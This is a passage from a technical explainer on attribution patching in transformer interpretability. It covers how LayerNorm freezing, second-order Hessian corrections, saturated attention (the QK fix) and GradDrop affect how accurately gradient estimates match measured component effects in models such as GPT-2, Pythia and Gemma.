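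The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original GPT-2 Medium. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the change in behaviour. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

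Differentiating the scale gives confidence neurons a nonzero score, but that score may be inaccurate. If a neuron's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and makes up 10% of its squared length, its score for a logit difference of 4 is −0.4. This predicts that removing the neuron would raise the difference by 0.4, but the actual rise is 0.22. A researcher looking for confidence neurons would find this neuron by differentiating the scale and miss it by freezing the scale, but would still have to ablate it to measure its effect.

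### Choosing between the two

Freezing the scale makes sense if we want to divide up the logit difference that the model produced. The direct scores then add up to it, apart from the bias, and each score depends only on what the component wrote and on one scale that all components share. With a differentiated scale, the same output can get different scores depending on the rest of the stream, which is awkward if the aim is to describe what the head writes. Suppose a head has a frozen-scale score of 0.5 and makes up 5% of the stream's squared length. Its differentiated score is 0.3 if the logit difference is 4, and 0.7 if it is −4.

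Freezing the final scale is also harmless if we only want to know why "Mary" ranks above "John". The scale multiplies the contributions to both logits by the same positive number, so it can't reverse their order except where the constant bias determines which logit is larger. The scale does affect how strong the preference is.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output, also rely on freezing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. For each prompt, they fix the attention weights and LayerNorm denominators at their values from the original run. This makes the connections between features linear, so the contributions to each feature's input can be summed. But a feature that works only by increasing the residual stream's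 norm would have almost no connection to the logits in the graph, however much it changed the model's confidence.

If we instead want to know what would happen without a component, freezing the scale leaves out a real causal path. Nanda considers freezing principled as long as the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything meaningful, and "pretty broken" if it does. Confidence neurons show that some models do use LayerNorm this way. When Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm at once, the original model broke, so the success of fine-tuning without LayerNorm doesn't show that the original model made no meaningful use of it.

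Differentiating through the scale is therefore the natural default for predicting an ablation, although it won't always give the smaller error. Methods such as RelP and GIM freeze the LayerNorm scales but also change other parts of the backward pass, so their overall accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. On a particular model and task, we can run the backward pass once with the scales frozen and once without. If the two scores for a component differ substantially, that component is worth ablating directly.

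## How closely do the scores match measured effects, and can the error be predicted?

LayerNorm is only one source of error in the gradient scores. Researchers measure the total error from all the nonlinearities by patching or ablating many components and comparing each measured effect with the component's score.

### Good for heads, poor for the residual stream

Nanda published a comparison of gradient estimates with measured effects in 2023, using the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. He copied activations one at a time from the original run into the contrasting run and plotted the measured effects against the estimates. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside them. They were also good for the outputs of whole layers, except the first MLP. They were poor for the residual stream, although they still showed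 roughly where the information about the names moved.

Nanda also noticed an anomaly with backup heads, which adjust their attention when a name mover stops working. These adjustments can cancel the loss over the full step from one prompt to the other, but not partway through. The gradient can therefore give a redundant head a large score even if the model would compensate fully for losing it. He considers this partly an advantage, because it reveals a head that patching alone would miss.

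His test covers one task in one small model, and he reports no error figures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on several models. In these tests, they replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random one:

| What they patched | Models | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4.1–7.4% |
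| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4.3–6.2% |
| Neurons before the activation function | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 32.8–35.4% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42.1–45.4% |
| MLP layer outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% |

The figures for heads and the residual stream fit Nanda's results, and those for neurons confirm that it is better to score a neuron after its activation function. The large error for MLP layers doesn't fit his results. This may be because a random token changes an MLP's output much more than swapping one name for another, but the two tests also used different models.

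### Why the relative size of a change matters

LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its scale before later layers read it. If a head's output changes by a vector of length 5, the next layer's input changes by about 5% when the stream has length 100 and by about 50% when it has length 10.

A linear estimate gets worse as the change gets larger. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change in a component's output, $g$ the gradient of the metric at the original output $a$, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

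$$f(a + \delta) - f(a) = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + R ,$$

where the remainder $R$ contains the third-order and higher terms. The gradient estimate is the first term. Because the second term grows with the square of the change, doubling $\delta$ roughly doubles the error as a fraction of the estimate.

This helps explain why the residual stream is the hardest case, since patching it can change a layer's whole input at once. The first MLP is also difficult because few components write to the stream before it, so its output makes up a large share of the stream's total.

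The scores match measured effects very closely for SAE latents, because each latent usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 small and found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between estimated and measured effects.

The baseline affects the error for the same reason. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, the median error was 13.2% when Zhang and Wang set outputs to zero and 4.9% when they used values from another prompt. Zeroing gave the larger error in four of the five settings where they compared the two. The plain input-times-gradient score, which always uses a zero baseline, is therefore often less accurate than attribution patching.

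### Errors on the most important heads

A median over all heads can hide large errors on the few that matter most. Zhang and Wang therefore focus their main experiment on the five components with the largest measured effects. It covers 14 model-task combinations, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, completing facts, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

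Their measure, the *top-5 relative error*, averages the absolute errors on those five components and divides by the range of the measured effects. Suppose the five largest effects are 2, −1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the estimates are 1.4, −0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The average absolute error is 0.3 and the effects range from −1 to 2, so the top-5 relative error is $0.3/3$, or 10%, even though the estimate for the largest effect is 30% too low.

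The gradient's error ranged from 7.41% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than to 68.65% for Pythia-410M on factual completion. For all five models tested, it was between 15% and 22% on IOI and between 42% and 69% on factual completion. Larger models were not consistently worse. For example, the IOI error was 18.07% for GPT-2 small and 19.78% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has over 60 times as many parameters.

The contrasts also differed between tasks, so we can't conclude that factual recall is inherently harder to approximate. For IOI, Zhang and Wang swapped names, while for the other two tasks they put a random token in the third position. On Greater-Than, that position comes before the year, so the contrast doesn't isolate how the model handles the year.

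The metric is the log-probability of the correct token, so the results may not carry over exactly to logit differences. Zhang and Wang compared the two metrics on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, scored before the activation function. The error was 40.9% for log-probability and 38.9% for the logit difference, a gap well within the uncertainty. However, the errors for probability and log-probability agreed to within 0.03%, which suggests that these neurons had tiny effects. The choice of metric could matter more for heads that change the prediction substantially.

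### Does the curvature come from the component or from later layers?

The Hessian in the formula above describes the curvature of the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang argue that this downstream curvature causes most of the error, and that curvature at the component itself matters little. This has to be true for a head's output, because the output enters the residual stream through a linear map and any curvature must come later.

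For a neuron scored before its activation function, there are two possible sources. Let $z$ be the neuron's input, $\phi$ its activation function, and $F$ the metric as a function of its output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = F''(\phi(z))\,\phi'(z)^2 + F'(\phi(z))\,\phi''(z) .$$

The first term comes from downstream curvature. The second comes from the neuron's own curvature, multiplied by the downstream slope $F'$.

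Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with $\phi''(z)$ alone. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

But this comparison omits the factor $F'$, the downstream slope. If that slope is 0.01, a correction without it is 100 times too large, even when everything after the neuron is linear. A low correlation with $\phi''$ therefore doesn't show that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

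Their measurements before and after the activation function are more informative. In Pythia-410M, the median error for neurons was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. Both estimates go through the same later layers, so most of the extra error probably comes from the activation function itself. Downstream curvature is therefore a doubtful explanation for these neurons, although the evidence for it is strong for heads. The correction that Zhang and Wang propose applies in either case, because the full Hessian includes the curvature of both the activation function and the later layers.

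### Adding the second-order term

The correction adds the Hessian term to the gradient estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

In the earlier example $f(a) = 2a + 0.5a^2$, removing a component whose output is 1 means $\delta = -1$, and the gradient estimate is −3. The second derivative is 1, so the correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times (-1)^2 = 0.5$. The corrected estimate of −2.5 is exact because a quadratic has no terms above second order.

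We don't need to build the whole Hessian, which for a head output with 64 entries would have 4,096 entries. The product $H\delta$ is enough, and a second backward pass supplies it:

```
g = gradient(m, a, keep_graph=True)
estimate = dot(g, delta)
Hd = gradient(estimate, a)          # Hessian times delta
corrected = estimate + 0.5 * dot(delta, Hd)
```

Here `delta` is a constant. The first backward pass must keep its own computation graph so that the second can differentiate the gradient. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

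For large changes, a second-order correction can make the gradient estimate worse because it omits the higher-order terms. For example, let $f(x) = x + x^2 - 0.9x^3$ and move from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$. The true effect is 1.1 and the gradient estimate is 1. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 2, because the correction leaves out the cubic term of $-0.9$, which would cancel most of the increase.

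We can reduce this problem by splitting the change into $K$ equal steps and recomputing the gradient and Hessian at the start of each. In the example, the error of the corrected estimate is then $0.9/K^2$, so five steps give an estimate of 1.136. Zhang and Wang prove a general bound on the error that shrinks at the same rate if the Hessian changes smoothly along the path.

The rate at which the Hessian changes also affects which components need several steps. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang's median estimate of this rate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. This fits Nanda's expectation that linear estimates work best near the end of a network. But in Gemma-2-2B the rate was roughly the same at every depth, so a late layer is not a reliable sign of a good estimate in every model.

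### Results of the correction

The table gives the top-5 relative error in per cent for every combination and method. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path to the baseline, here at ten points. Integrated Hessians is a related method for measuring interactions, and GIM alters the backward pass. GT stands for Greater-Than, and a dash means Zhang and Wang report no result.

| Model and task | Gradient only | GIM | Integrated Hessians | Integrated gradients | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Prompts |
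|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 54.71 | 10.15 | 3.30 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 100 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 34.07 | 22.22 | 17.26 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 280 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 24.75 | 8.13 | 3.16 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 25.65 | 10.54 | 6.63 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 30.56 | – | – | 8.42 | 3.54 | 50 |
| GPT-2 small, GT | 44.06 | 41.35 | 37.25 | 32.98 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 200 |
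| Pythia-410M, GT | 35.68 | 39.65 | 28.48 | 24.62 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GT | 7.41 | – | – | – | 0.62 | – | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GT | 19.51 | 21.17 | – | – | 7.75 | 6.51 | 200 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 75.07 | 65.94 | 63.91 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57 | 63.25 | 35.52 | 31.95 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 77.68 | 44.41 | 40.57 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 55 |
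| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 71.35 | – | – | 50.50 | 48.69 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 89.50 | – | – | 56.97 | 56.93 | 55 |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, and five steps reduced it in all 13 cases with a result. For Llama-3.1-8B on the IOI task, five steps cut the error from 19.78% to 3.54%. The low figures for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than are less certain. The task needs a two-digit number to be a single token, but Gemma's tokeniser splits it. Zhang and Wang omitted the other methods for this reason, and they don't explain how they obtained the two values they report.

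The exception is Pythia-410M on IOI, where one step raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for a second-order approximation, as in the cubic example. Five steps reduced the error to 18.03%, slightly below that of the plain gradient.

Some of the remaining 18% error may not come from curvature. If the error fell with the square of the number of steps, five steps would reduce 47.48% to about 2%. Integrated gradients should also approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, because adding up the slope along the whole path gives the total change. But the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. On factual completion, the errors stayed between 32% and 64% even with integrated gradients. The unexplained error could come from rounding, or from a mismatch between the run that receives the patch and the run used to compute the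 gradient.

On Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, ten for each of 1,024 heads. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 GPU-days per task, and they didn't run it. They explain that their correction needs less compute because it computes one Hessian product for all components together. But if every component changes in that product, each component's correction includes its interactions with the others.

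In the earlier example $f = a_1 a_2$, with $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$, removing the first component lowers $f$ by 6, exactly as the gradient predicts. The second derivative of $f$ with respect to that component is zero, so the estimate needs no correction. But a joint Hessian product adds 3 to each component's estimate, changing both from −6 to −3. The corrected estimates sum to −6, the true effect of removing both components, but each is wrong for removing one alone. Zhang and Wang's formulas instead use only each component's own second-order term, and computing that exactly generally takes a separate calculation for each component. The errors in the table are still informative because they compare the resulting scores with real patching, but an exact correction takes more computation than two backward passes per prompt.

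### Flagging unreliable scores

The Hessian term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a *reliability score*, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|} .$$

Despite the name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. In the quadratic example, the score is $0.5/3$, or about 0.17, when we remove the component. When we instead replace its output of 1 with 0.8, the score falls to $0.02/0.6$, or about 0.03.

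Zhang and Wang tested how well this score detects relative errors above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), and 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad (precision).

These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with only about 3% of those for components below the threshold. Nearly two thirds of the estimates flagged as bad were actually fine, so the score is more useful for ruling out bad estimates than for identifying them.

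The detector performed much better when the changes were not tiny. Zhang and Wang used a common measure, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. This was 0.70 overall, but above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest changes. The same was true when they grouped components by measured effect, but that grouping requires patching everything first.

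Zhang and Wang recommend computing the gradient scores for every component and correcting only those with a high $\tilde{R}$. However, $\tilde{R}$ already contains the second-order term, so calculating it for every component involves most of the computation needed to apply the one-step correction to all of them. It makes more sense to use $\tilde{R}$ to choose which components should get the five-step correction or an actual patch.

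A low $\tilde{R}$ doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In the earlier example $f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ at $a = 3$, the second derivative is zero, so $\tilde{R}$ is zero and the correction leaves the estimated drop at 3, when the true drop is 2. Using five steps improves the estimate to 2.4, because the last step starts in the flat region below 1. Real models mostly use smoother activation functions, but these can also be nearly linear at the starting point and curve further away. Saturated attention is a common example.

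### A head that the gradient misses

These errors can cause a search to miss important heads. Over 50 IOI prompts, Zhang and Wang measured an effect of 0.765 for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Someone who patched only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed it, as would someone who patched the top 26, the number of heads in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

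The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3, so it correctly flagged the estimate as unreliable. But the correction recovered less than half of the missing effect, so higher-order terms or another source of error must account for the rest. Zhang and Wang say that the gradient tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large outputs, which change a lot when the names are swapped.

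They describe L4H11 as a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has already occurred. Their role labels need checking against the original work, because they call head 9.9 a negative name mover and head 10.7 a name mover, while Wang and colleagues label them the other way round. The label doesn't affect the measured effect or the rank.

### Accurate sizes and accurate rankings

L4H11's score was wrong in both size and rank, but one kind of error doesn't imply the other. If every score is exactly half the true effect, the ranking is still perfect. If two heads have effects of 1.00 and 0.98, errors of only 2% can reverse their order.

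To compare rankings, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute scores over prompts and calculated Kendall's $\tau$, the proportion of pairs in the same order as the measured effects minus the proportion in the opposite order. The highest $\tau$ was 0.72 (about 86% of pairs in the right order), for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, where the top-5 error was 51.71%. The lowest was 0.35 (about 68%), for Pythia-410M on IOI, where the top-5 error was only 22.34%.

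Kendall's $\tau$ gives equal weight to every pair, including pairs of heads that do almost nothing. The overlap between the true top five heads and the gradient's top five is a more useful measure for finding the heads that drive a behaviour. Averaged over prompts, the gradient's top five included 81.6% of the true top five for Pythia-410M on IOI, despite the low $\tau$, but only 47.3% for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, despite the high $\tau$. The second result may be partly because averaging scores over prompts before ranking evens out some of the errors on individual prompts.

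The correction changed Kendall's $\tau$ by at most 0.015, even where it made the errors much smaller. It improved the ranking mostly near the top. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the estimated top ten included 80% of the true top ten before the correction and 90% after it, and the overlap for the top 20 rose from 95% to 100%. On Greater-Than, five correction steps raised the overlap for the top five from 70.1% to 83.2%. For Pythia-410M on IOI, however, the one-step correction pushed some important heads out of the top five.

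### Errors that recur

The reliability score applies to one component on one prompt. Errors may also be predictable from earlier measurements. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates of the logit difference with exact effects in GPT-2. Four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another. On a single prompt, many components' errors also had the same sign.

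Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily fix the scores. If a head's errors are random, with a typical size of 0.3, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts reduces the error to about 0.01. But if the score is 0.3 too low on every prompt, the average is still 0.3 too low. Because the errors are concentrated in a few components, checking is more efficient if one can find those components. The components with the largest scores are a reasonable place to start, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a large effect doesn't imply a large error. They also find that reducing the average error doesn't always help to identify the ten most important components.

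The accuracy of gradient estimates on one model is a poor guide to their accuracy on another, even for the same kind of component. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They changed the instructions, for example from "left" to "right", and patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates the movements. The estimates closely matched the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. So residual-stream estimates aren't always poor, but the only way to check them on a new model is to patch some of its layers.

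## Why do saturated attention and cancelling paths hide important components?

When a researcher patches components in order of their gradient scores, a false positive (a high score without a real effect) wastes only one forward pass, but a false negative (a large effect with a low score) can take many passes to find. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 components, and nine of the ten most important ones are among the top 20 scores, while the tenth ranks 30,000th. The first 20 passes find nine of them, but finding the tenth takes another 29,980.

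In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two causes of such misses: attention that hardly responds to small changes, and paths whose effects nearly cancel. They proposed a remedy for each and called the corrected method AtP\*.

### Attention on the flat part of a curve

An attention head gives each token position $j$ a score $s_j$, the rescaled dot product of the current token's query with the key at position $j$. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If we change only the key at position $t$, all the other scores stay the same, so we can collect them in a constant $C = \sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_j}$. The weight on position $t$ is then

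$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t} + C} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = s_t - \log C .$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep around $z = 0$ and almost flat at both ends. Attention in the flat regions is called *saturated*. The position gets half of the head's attention at $z = 0$ and 99.3% at $z = 5$. The slope of the curve, $p_t(1 - p_t)$, is 0.25 at $z = 0$ but only 0.0066 at $z = 5$.

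Suppose that patching a key moves $z$ from 5 to −1. The attention weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, a change of −0.724. The gradient predicts a change of $-6 \times 0.0066$, or −0.040, which is 18 times too small. The table compares this with other changes:

| Change in $z$ | True change in attention | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to −0.5 | −0.245 | −0.235 |
| 5 to −1 | −0.724 | −0.040 |
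| −1 to 5 | +0.724 | +1.180 |
| −5 to 5 | +0.987 | +0.066 |

The prediction is good for the small change in the steep region. For the move from −1 to 5, it is too large, since the weight starts at 0.269 and the predicted increase would take it above 1. That would give a false positive, which patching would reveal. Starting in the flat region is more dangerous because the small gradient can hide an important key. This can happen when a head attends almost entirely to "Mary" on the original prompt but would attend elsewhere with a key from the contrasting prompt. Whether saturation hides a key or exaggerates its effect therefore depends partly on which run supplies the gradient.

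### Recomputing the attention weights

The remedy, which Kramár and colleagues call the QK fix, is to calculate the change in attention exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For a query, one takes the query from the contrasting prompt, combines it with the original keys, and runs the softmax again to get new weights $p'_j$. The estimated effect on the metric $m$ is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial p_j} .$$

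In the example, suppose each unit of attention on "Mary" adds 2 to the logit difference, compared with placing it on the other tokens. The ordinary gradient predicts that patching the key changes the logit difference by −0.08. With the fix, the prediction is $-0.724 \times 2$, or −1.45.

Recomputing all the query patches for a head takes about as much work as its ordinary attention calculation. Key patches take more work because each key affects the attention weights of the query at its own position and every later query. With $T$ tokens, there are up to $T$ keys to patch, and each patch requires recomputing up to $T$ weights for each of up to $T$ queries. The simple method therefore takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head, or about a billion for a 1,000-token prompt.

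Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the sigmoid. When one key changes, the weight on its position changes, and the other positions share the remaining attention in the same proportions as before. For each query, the estimated effect therefore simplifies to

$$(p'_t - p_t)\,(g_t - \bar{g}) ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the weight on position $t$, and $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient for the other positions, weighted by their share of the attention. Adding this up over the queries gives the score for the key. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model takes less compute than two forward passes.

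Saturation affects values and head outputs less because they don't go straight into a softmax. A head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by attention weights, so it is linear in the values if the weights stay fixed. That output is added to a residual stream containing the outputs of many other components, so patching it usually changes the input to the next nonlinearity only slightly, whereas patching a query completely replaces one of the two inputs to the attention scores. When Kramár and colleagues compared true and estimated ranks in Pythia-12B, many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot.

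The fix changes only the scores of the queries and keys themselves, so earlier components can still get scores that are too low. For example, if an early head influences the answer only by changing a later head's query, its gradient passes through the later head's softmax and is tiny when that attention is saturated. Scoring the connection from the early head to the later head's query, and applying the fix there, can correct this. Kramár and colleagues describe such a version, together with a similar correction for neurons on the flat part of their activation function. The fix takes much more computation for connections than for single components, because each earlier component changes the query or key by a different amount.

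### When a small error wipes out the score

Cancellation can hide a component even if every part of the estimate is fairly accurate. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the direct effect is exact but the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

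The error in the indirect part is 0.09, which is 90% of the total effect. In general, the relative error in the total is the relative error in the indirect part multiplied by $|I_{\text{indirect}}| / |I_{\text{total}}|$, which is 9 here. If the gradient had underestimated the indirect part by 10%, the estimate would have been 0.19. The component would then rank higher, and patching would reveal its true effect. Cancellation therefore matters for the search when the errors happen to make the two estimated parts nearly equal in size and an effect of 0.10 is large compared with the effects of other components.

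### Dropping one layer's gradient at a time

*GradDrop*, the second remedy, breaks up the cancellation by leaving out part of the gradient. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. Only the paths that avoid the layer then count towards the score. In outline, for one prompt:

```
total[c] = 0 for each component c
for each layer:
    grad = gradient(m, act, zero_through=layer)
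    for each component c:
        total[c] += abs(sum((other[c] - act[c]) * grad[c]))
score[c] = total[c] / (number_of_layers - 1)
```

Suppose the model has 24 layers, the component in the example is in layer 5, and its indirect effect runs only through layer 10. Dropping layer 10 removes the indirect effect and leaves an estimate of 1.00. Dropping layer 5 gives zero because it cuts off the component's own output. Dropping any one of the other 22 layers leaves the estimate at 0.01. The GradDrop score is $(1.00 + 0 + 22 \times 0.01)/23$, or 0.053, about five times the original estimate.

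The average divides by 23 rather than 24 because one pass always drops the component's own layer. A component whose only effect is a direct effect of 1.00 therefore keeps a score of 1.00. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents results from different passes from cancelling.

The GradDrop score is useful for ranking components, but it no longer estimates the size of an effect. In a deeper model, the same component would get a lower score, because more of the passes would leave the cancellation in place. A component whose direct and indirect effects are +1.00 and −1.00 has no total effect, but its GradDrop score is $1.00/23$, or 0.043, almost as high as that of the component with a true effect of 0.10. This error is acceptable in a filter because it wastes only one pass. GradDrop also can't lower a score much. If only three later layers affect what a component does in the 24-layer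 model, its GradDrop score is at least $20/23$, or 87%, of its ordinary score.

GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer but doesn't repeat the forward passes. Reusing intermediate results cuts the backward work roughly in half, so a 24-layer model needs the equivalent of 12.5 backward passes, or about 25 forward passes. Plain attribution patching needs the equivalent of about four forward passes in total. GradDrop combines easily with the QK fix, since both use the gradients at the attention weights.

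To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons that GradDrop had moved far up the ranking. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so a direct path can't have been cancelling an indirect one. Two indirect paths may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop would also detect.

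### The search experiments

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments the components were single neurons, and in another they were the query, key, value and output of every attention head. They counted the same component at different token positions as separate components.

The experiments used three single pairs of prompts. The first asked for the country of a city, with Barcelona in the original prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. The second used an IOI sentence about Michael and Jessica. The third consisted of two unrelated passages from the Pile, to test whether the methods work without a carefully chosen contrast. The experiments also used two larger sets, one of 120 IOI pairs and one of 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

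They patched the components to measure their true effects, then calculated how many forward passes each method would have needed to find and verify the $K$ components with the largest effects. This count includes the computation of the scores. A perfect method would rank the components correctly without any computation, so it would need exactly $K$ passes to verify them.

The alternatives to gradients were more efficient ways of patching. The simplest patches components one by one in random order. The block method patches groups of components together, then searches inside the groups with the largest combined effects. A hierarchical version splits each group into three at each stage. The subsampling method patches many random sets and compares those that include a given component with those that don't. All the methods that patch several components together assume that effects roughly add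 up. Grouping can therefore also hide components through cancellation, since a block containing one effect of +1 and another of −1 can look unimportant.

Plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of the alternatives, even though the researchers had tuned the settings of the block, hierarchical and subsampling methods to minimise their compute. The two fixes improved it further. The QK fix produced most of the improvement for attention components on the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, while GradDrop recovered the worst false negatives for neurons, where the QK fix doesn't apply. Finding 90% of the top components was much easier than finding all of them, because the remaining false negatives were a small minority.

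GradDrop's extra backward passes made it look worse on a summary measure that gives finding the first few components as much weight as finding the next few hundred. The extra passes bring no benefit if the top ten components already have high scores, and are worthwhile only if the aim is to find nearly all the important components.

On the random passages, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective. GradDrop helped less on the larger sets, because two paths that nearly cancel on one prompt usually don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using both the QK fix and GradDrop for a single pair of prompts, the QK fix alone for attention components on many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons on many pairs.

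These experiments test how well the methods rank components, not how accurately they estimate effect sizes. They also cover only one family of models and mostly insert activations from the contrasting prompt into the original run. In a smaller test on IOI with the direction reversed, AtP\* performed noticeably worse, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation.

### Putting a limit on what the search missed

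Even with both fixes, a search may still miss something. Kramár and colleagues therefore use subsampling to estimate how large the effect of an unverified component could be. They set aside the components with the highest scores and repeatedly patch random sets of the others, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each component, they compute

$$d = (\text{average effect of sets with it}) - (\text{average effect of sets without it}) .$$

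If effects are additive, $d$ estimates the component's own effect, because the effects of the other components in the sets average out. With many sets, the 99% upper confidence limit on the effect's size is about $|d| + 2.33\,\mathrm{SE}$, where SE is the standard error of $d$. With $d = 0.02$ and a standard error of 0.01, the limit is 0.043. Four times as many sets would halve the standard error and lower the limit to 0.032, if $d$ stayed the same.

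The limit for the whole search is the largest of these individual limits, because a missed effect above a given size has to be ruled out for every component. In a demonstration, the researchers set aside the top 1,024 components and compared the limit with the true effects. The search had missed a large effect on a single pair of prompts, and the sampling found it fairly early. On a set of many pairs, there was no large effect to find, and the limit kept falling as they collected more samples.

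Each random set can use a different pair of prompts, so with many pairs the check takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair. But the limit is reliable only if interactions between components are small. If components interact only two at a time, the error in $d$ is the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. If that sum is 0.5 and the probability is 3%, $d$ is off by 0.015. The limit also relies on patching to define importance, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that patching can miss backup heads.

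### Cancellation between prompts

A component's effects can also cancel when we average them over prompts, even if no paths cancel within any single prompt. To measure this, Kramár and colleagues use a *cancellation ratio*:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x \Delta_c(x)\right|}{\sum_x |\Delta_c(x)|} ,$$

where $\Delta_c(x)$ is the measured effect of component $c$ on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. With effects of 2, 2, 2 and −2, it is $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. They report that such cancellation was frequent across their IOI pairs.

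Averaging absolute scores stops positive and negative scores from cancelling across prompts, but it can't restore a score that is already close to zero on each prompt because of cancelling paths. GradDrop can help with that, but if we then averaged signed scores, the scores of a head with an effect of 2 on one prompt and −2 on another would still cancel.

A component can also have a low average without any cancellation. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name. An effect of 0.6 on one sixth of the prompts and zero on the rest gives an average of 0.1, whether or not we take absolute values. To find such specialised components, we need to look at the scores on individual prompts.

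### What later work kept and disputed

Researchers still use gradients to choose which components to patch. Zhang and colleagues used this approach as the main baseline in their experiments of October 2026, and tested whether GradDrop improves the choice. In each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, they ranked all 14,336 neurons, patched the top few hundred, and kept the gradient estimates for the rest. They measured error as the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

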